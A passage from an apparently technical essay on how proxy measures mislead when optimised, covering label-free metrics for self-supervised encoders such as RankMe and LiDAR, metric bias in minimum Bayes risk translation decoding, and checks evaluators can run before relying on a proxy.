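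A representation that has not collapsed may still suit one task and not another. In *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* (2026), LeJEPA encoders had an effective rank of 108 to 115 at every positive weight tested, with no sign of collapse. They classified time series with 60% to 61% accuracy, compared with 54% for a random encoder, but their forecasts were worse than the random encoder's on all five datasets.

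The shuffling argument applies to all of these label-free measures. With disjoint augmentations, shuffling the vectors among images does not change the distances between views, the overall spread, the singular values or the two covariances. Alignment, uniformity, RankMe, LiDAR, intrinsic dimension and the LeJEPA loss therefore stay the same even if probe accuracy falls to near chance. Like the contrastive loss, these measures indicate quality only to the extent that the architecture and training avoid such arrangements.

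### Measuring with a proxy and optimizing it

A proxy that works as a measurement can fail once someone optimizes it. RankMe is easy to raise artificially. Stretching the weak directions of a representation until all have equal extent takes RankMe to its maximum, but adds no information, and a linear probe could undo the stretching. (LiDAR resists this trick, because stretching a direction scales both covariances equally.)

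*λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) made a similar change in training, adding a second SIGReg term to LeJEPA and applying it directly to the encoder's output. By several measures, the representations became substantially closer to normally distributed, but linear-probe accuracy fell by 1.4 points and nearest-neighbour accuracy by 4.3.

In translation, minimum Bayes risk decoding selects the candidate with the highest score on a metric. The gain in score overstates the gain in quality, as a simple model shows. Suppose that quality varies among 100 candidates with a standard deviation of 1, and that the metric adds an independent error of the same size, both normally distributed. The metric then has a respectable correlation of 0.71 with quality. The selected candidate scores 3.55 above average, but its quality is only 1.77 above average, because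 half of the apparent gain is error.

Scoring the result with a different metric only partly corrects this. If the second metric's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, it shows a gain of 2.66, still 50% more than the true gain. Metrics are likely to share errors when they are trained on the same human ratings or use the same reference translations. Selecting by the average of the two metrics would raise the true gain slightly, to 1.90.

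*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) found this pattern with translations by Google's Gemini. In human ratings, selecting outputs with a single learned metric did not generally improve on greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, but selecting with a combination of metrics did. Metrics not used in the selection still overestimated the quality of the selected outputs. In one example, two leading metrics, MetricX and XCOMET, both ranked a translation that wrongly described an item as out of stock above the alternatives, while the other metrics gave it lower scores.

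Results for single metrics differ in other studies, including Freitag and colleagues' experiment with BLEURT. The strength of the starting system may explain the difference. Raters preferred Gemini's greedy translations to the human references in every language pair, so there was little room for improvement, and the metric's errors could easily outweigh the real differences between candidates.

The simple model is also optimistic, because selection in that model always improves quality at least a little. Real metrics may badly overrate a few unusual outputs, such as fluent mistranslations. These are too rare in ordinary test data to affect a metric's correlation with human ratings, but a search through many candidates is likely to find them. Trying 20 training settings and keeping the one with the highest RankMe is a small search of this kind, and the selected model was 15.6 points below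 the best one.

### Checks before relying on a proxy

An evaluator should first test the proxy on the kind of decision it will inform. If the decision is between architectures, the evaluator should plot quality against the proxy for finished models of several architectures, with a different colour for each. A strong correlation across the checkpoints of one run doesn't show that the proxy can compare architectures. The evaluator should also report regret alongside correlation, and compare the proxy with simple alternatives such as training time, parameter count, representation length and an untrained encoder.

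Evaluators should test anything they tune, such as LeJEPA's exponent or the constants of a scaling law, on models they didn't use for tuning. For forecasts, these test models should be the largest available. The test should also include known failures, such as a Vision Transformer trained on images with hash pixels.

Even a small set of labels helps a great deal. With 1,000 labelled test images and an accuracy near 75%, the standard error is about 1.4 points. A test set of this size can't separate two good encoders, but it would clearly show that the encoder selected by RankMe in the random search was poor. The sensible procedure is to narrow the field to a handful of models with the proxy, then choose among them with the labels.

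For translation, the evaluator should score translations of natural source text with at least one metric that had no role in training or selection, though this metric may share errors with the ones that did. Bilingual raters should then compare the new system's outputs with the old system's, without knowing which is which and without seeing a reference translation, which could bias them. They should rate a random sample as well as the outputs whose scores rose most, since those scores are the most likely to be inflated by an error in the metric. If the team optimizes the same metric further, it will need new ratings, because the old ones apply to outputs the system no longer produces.
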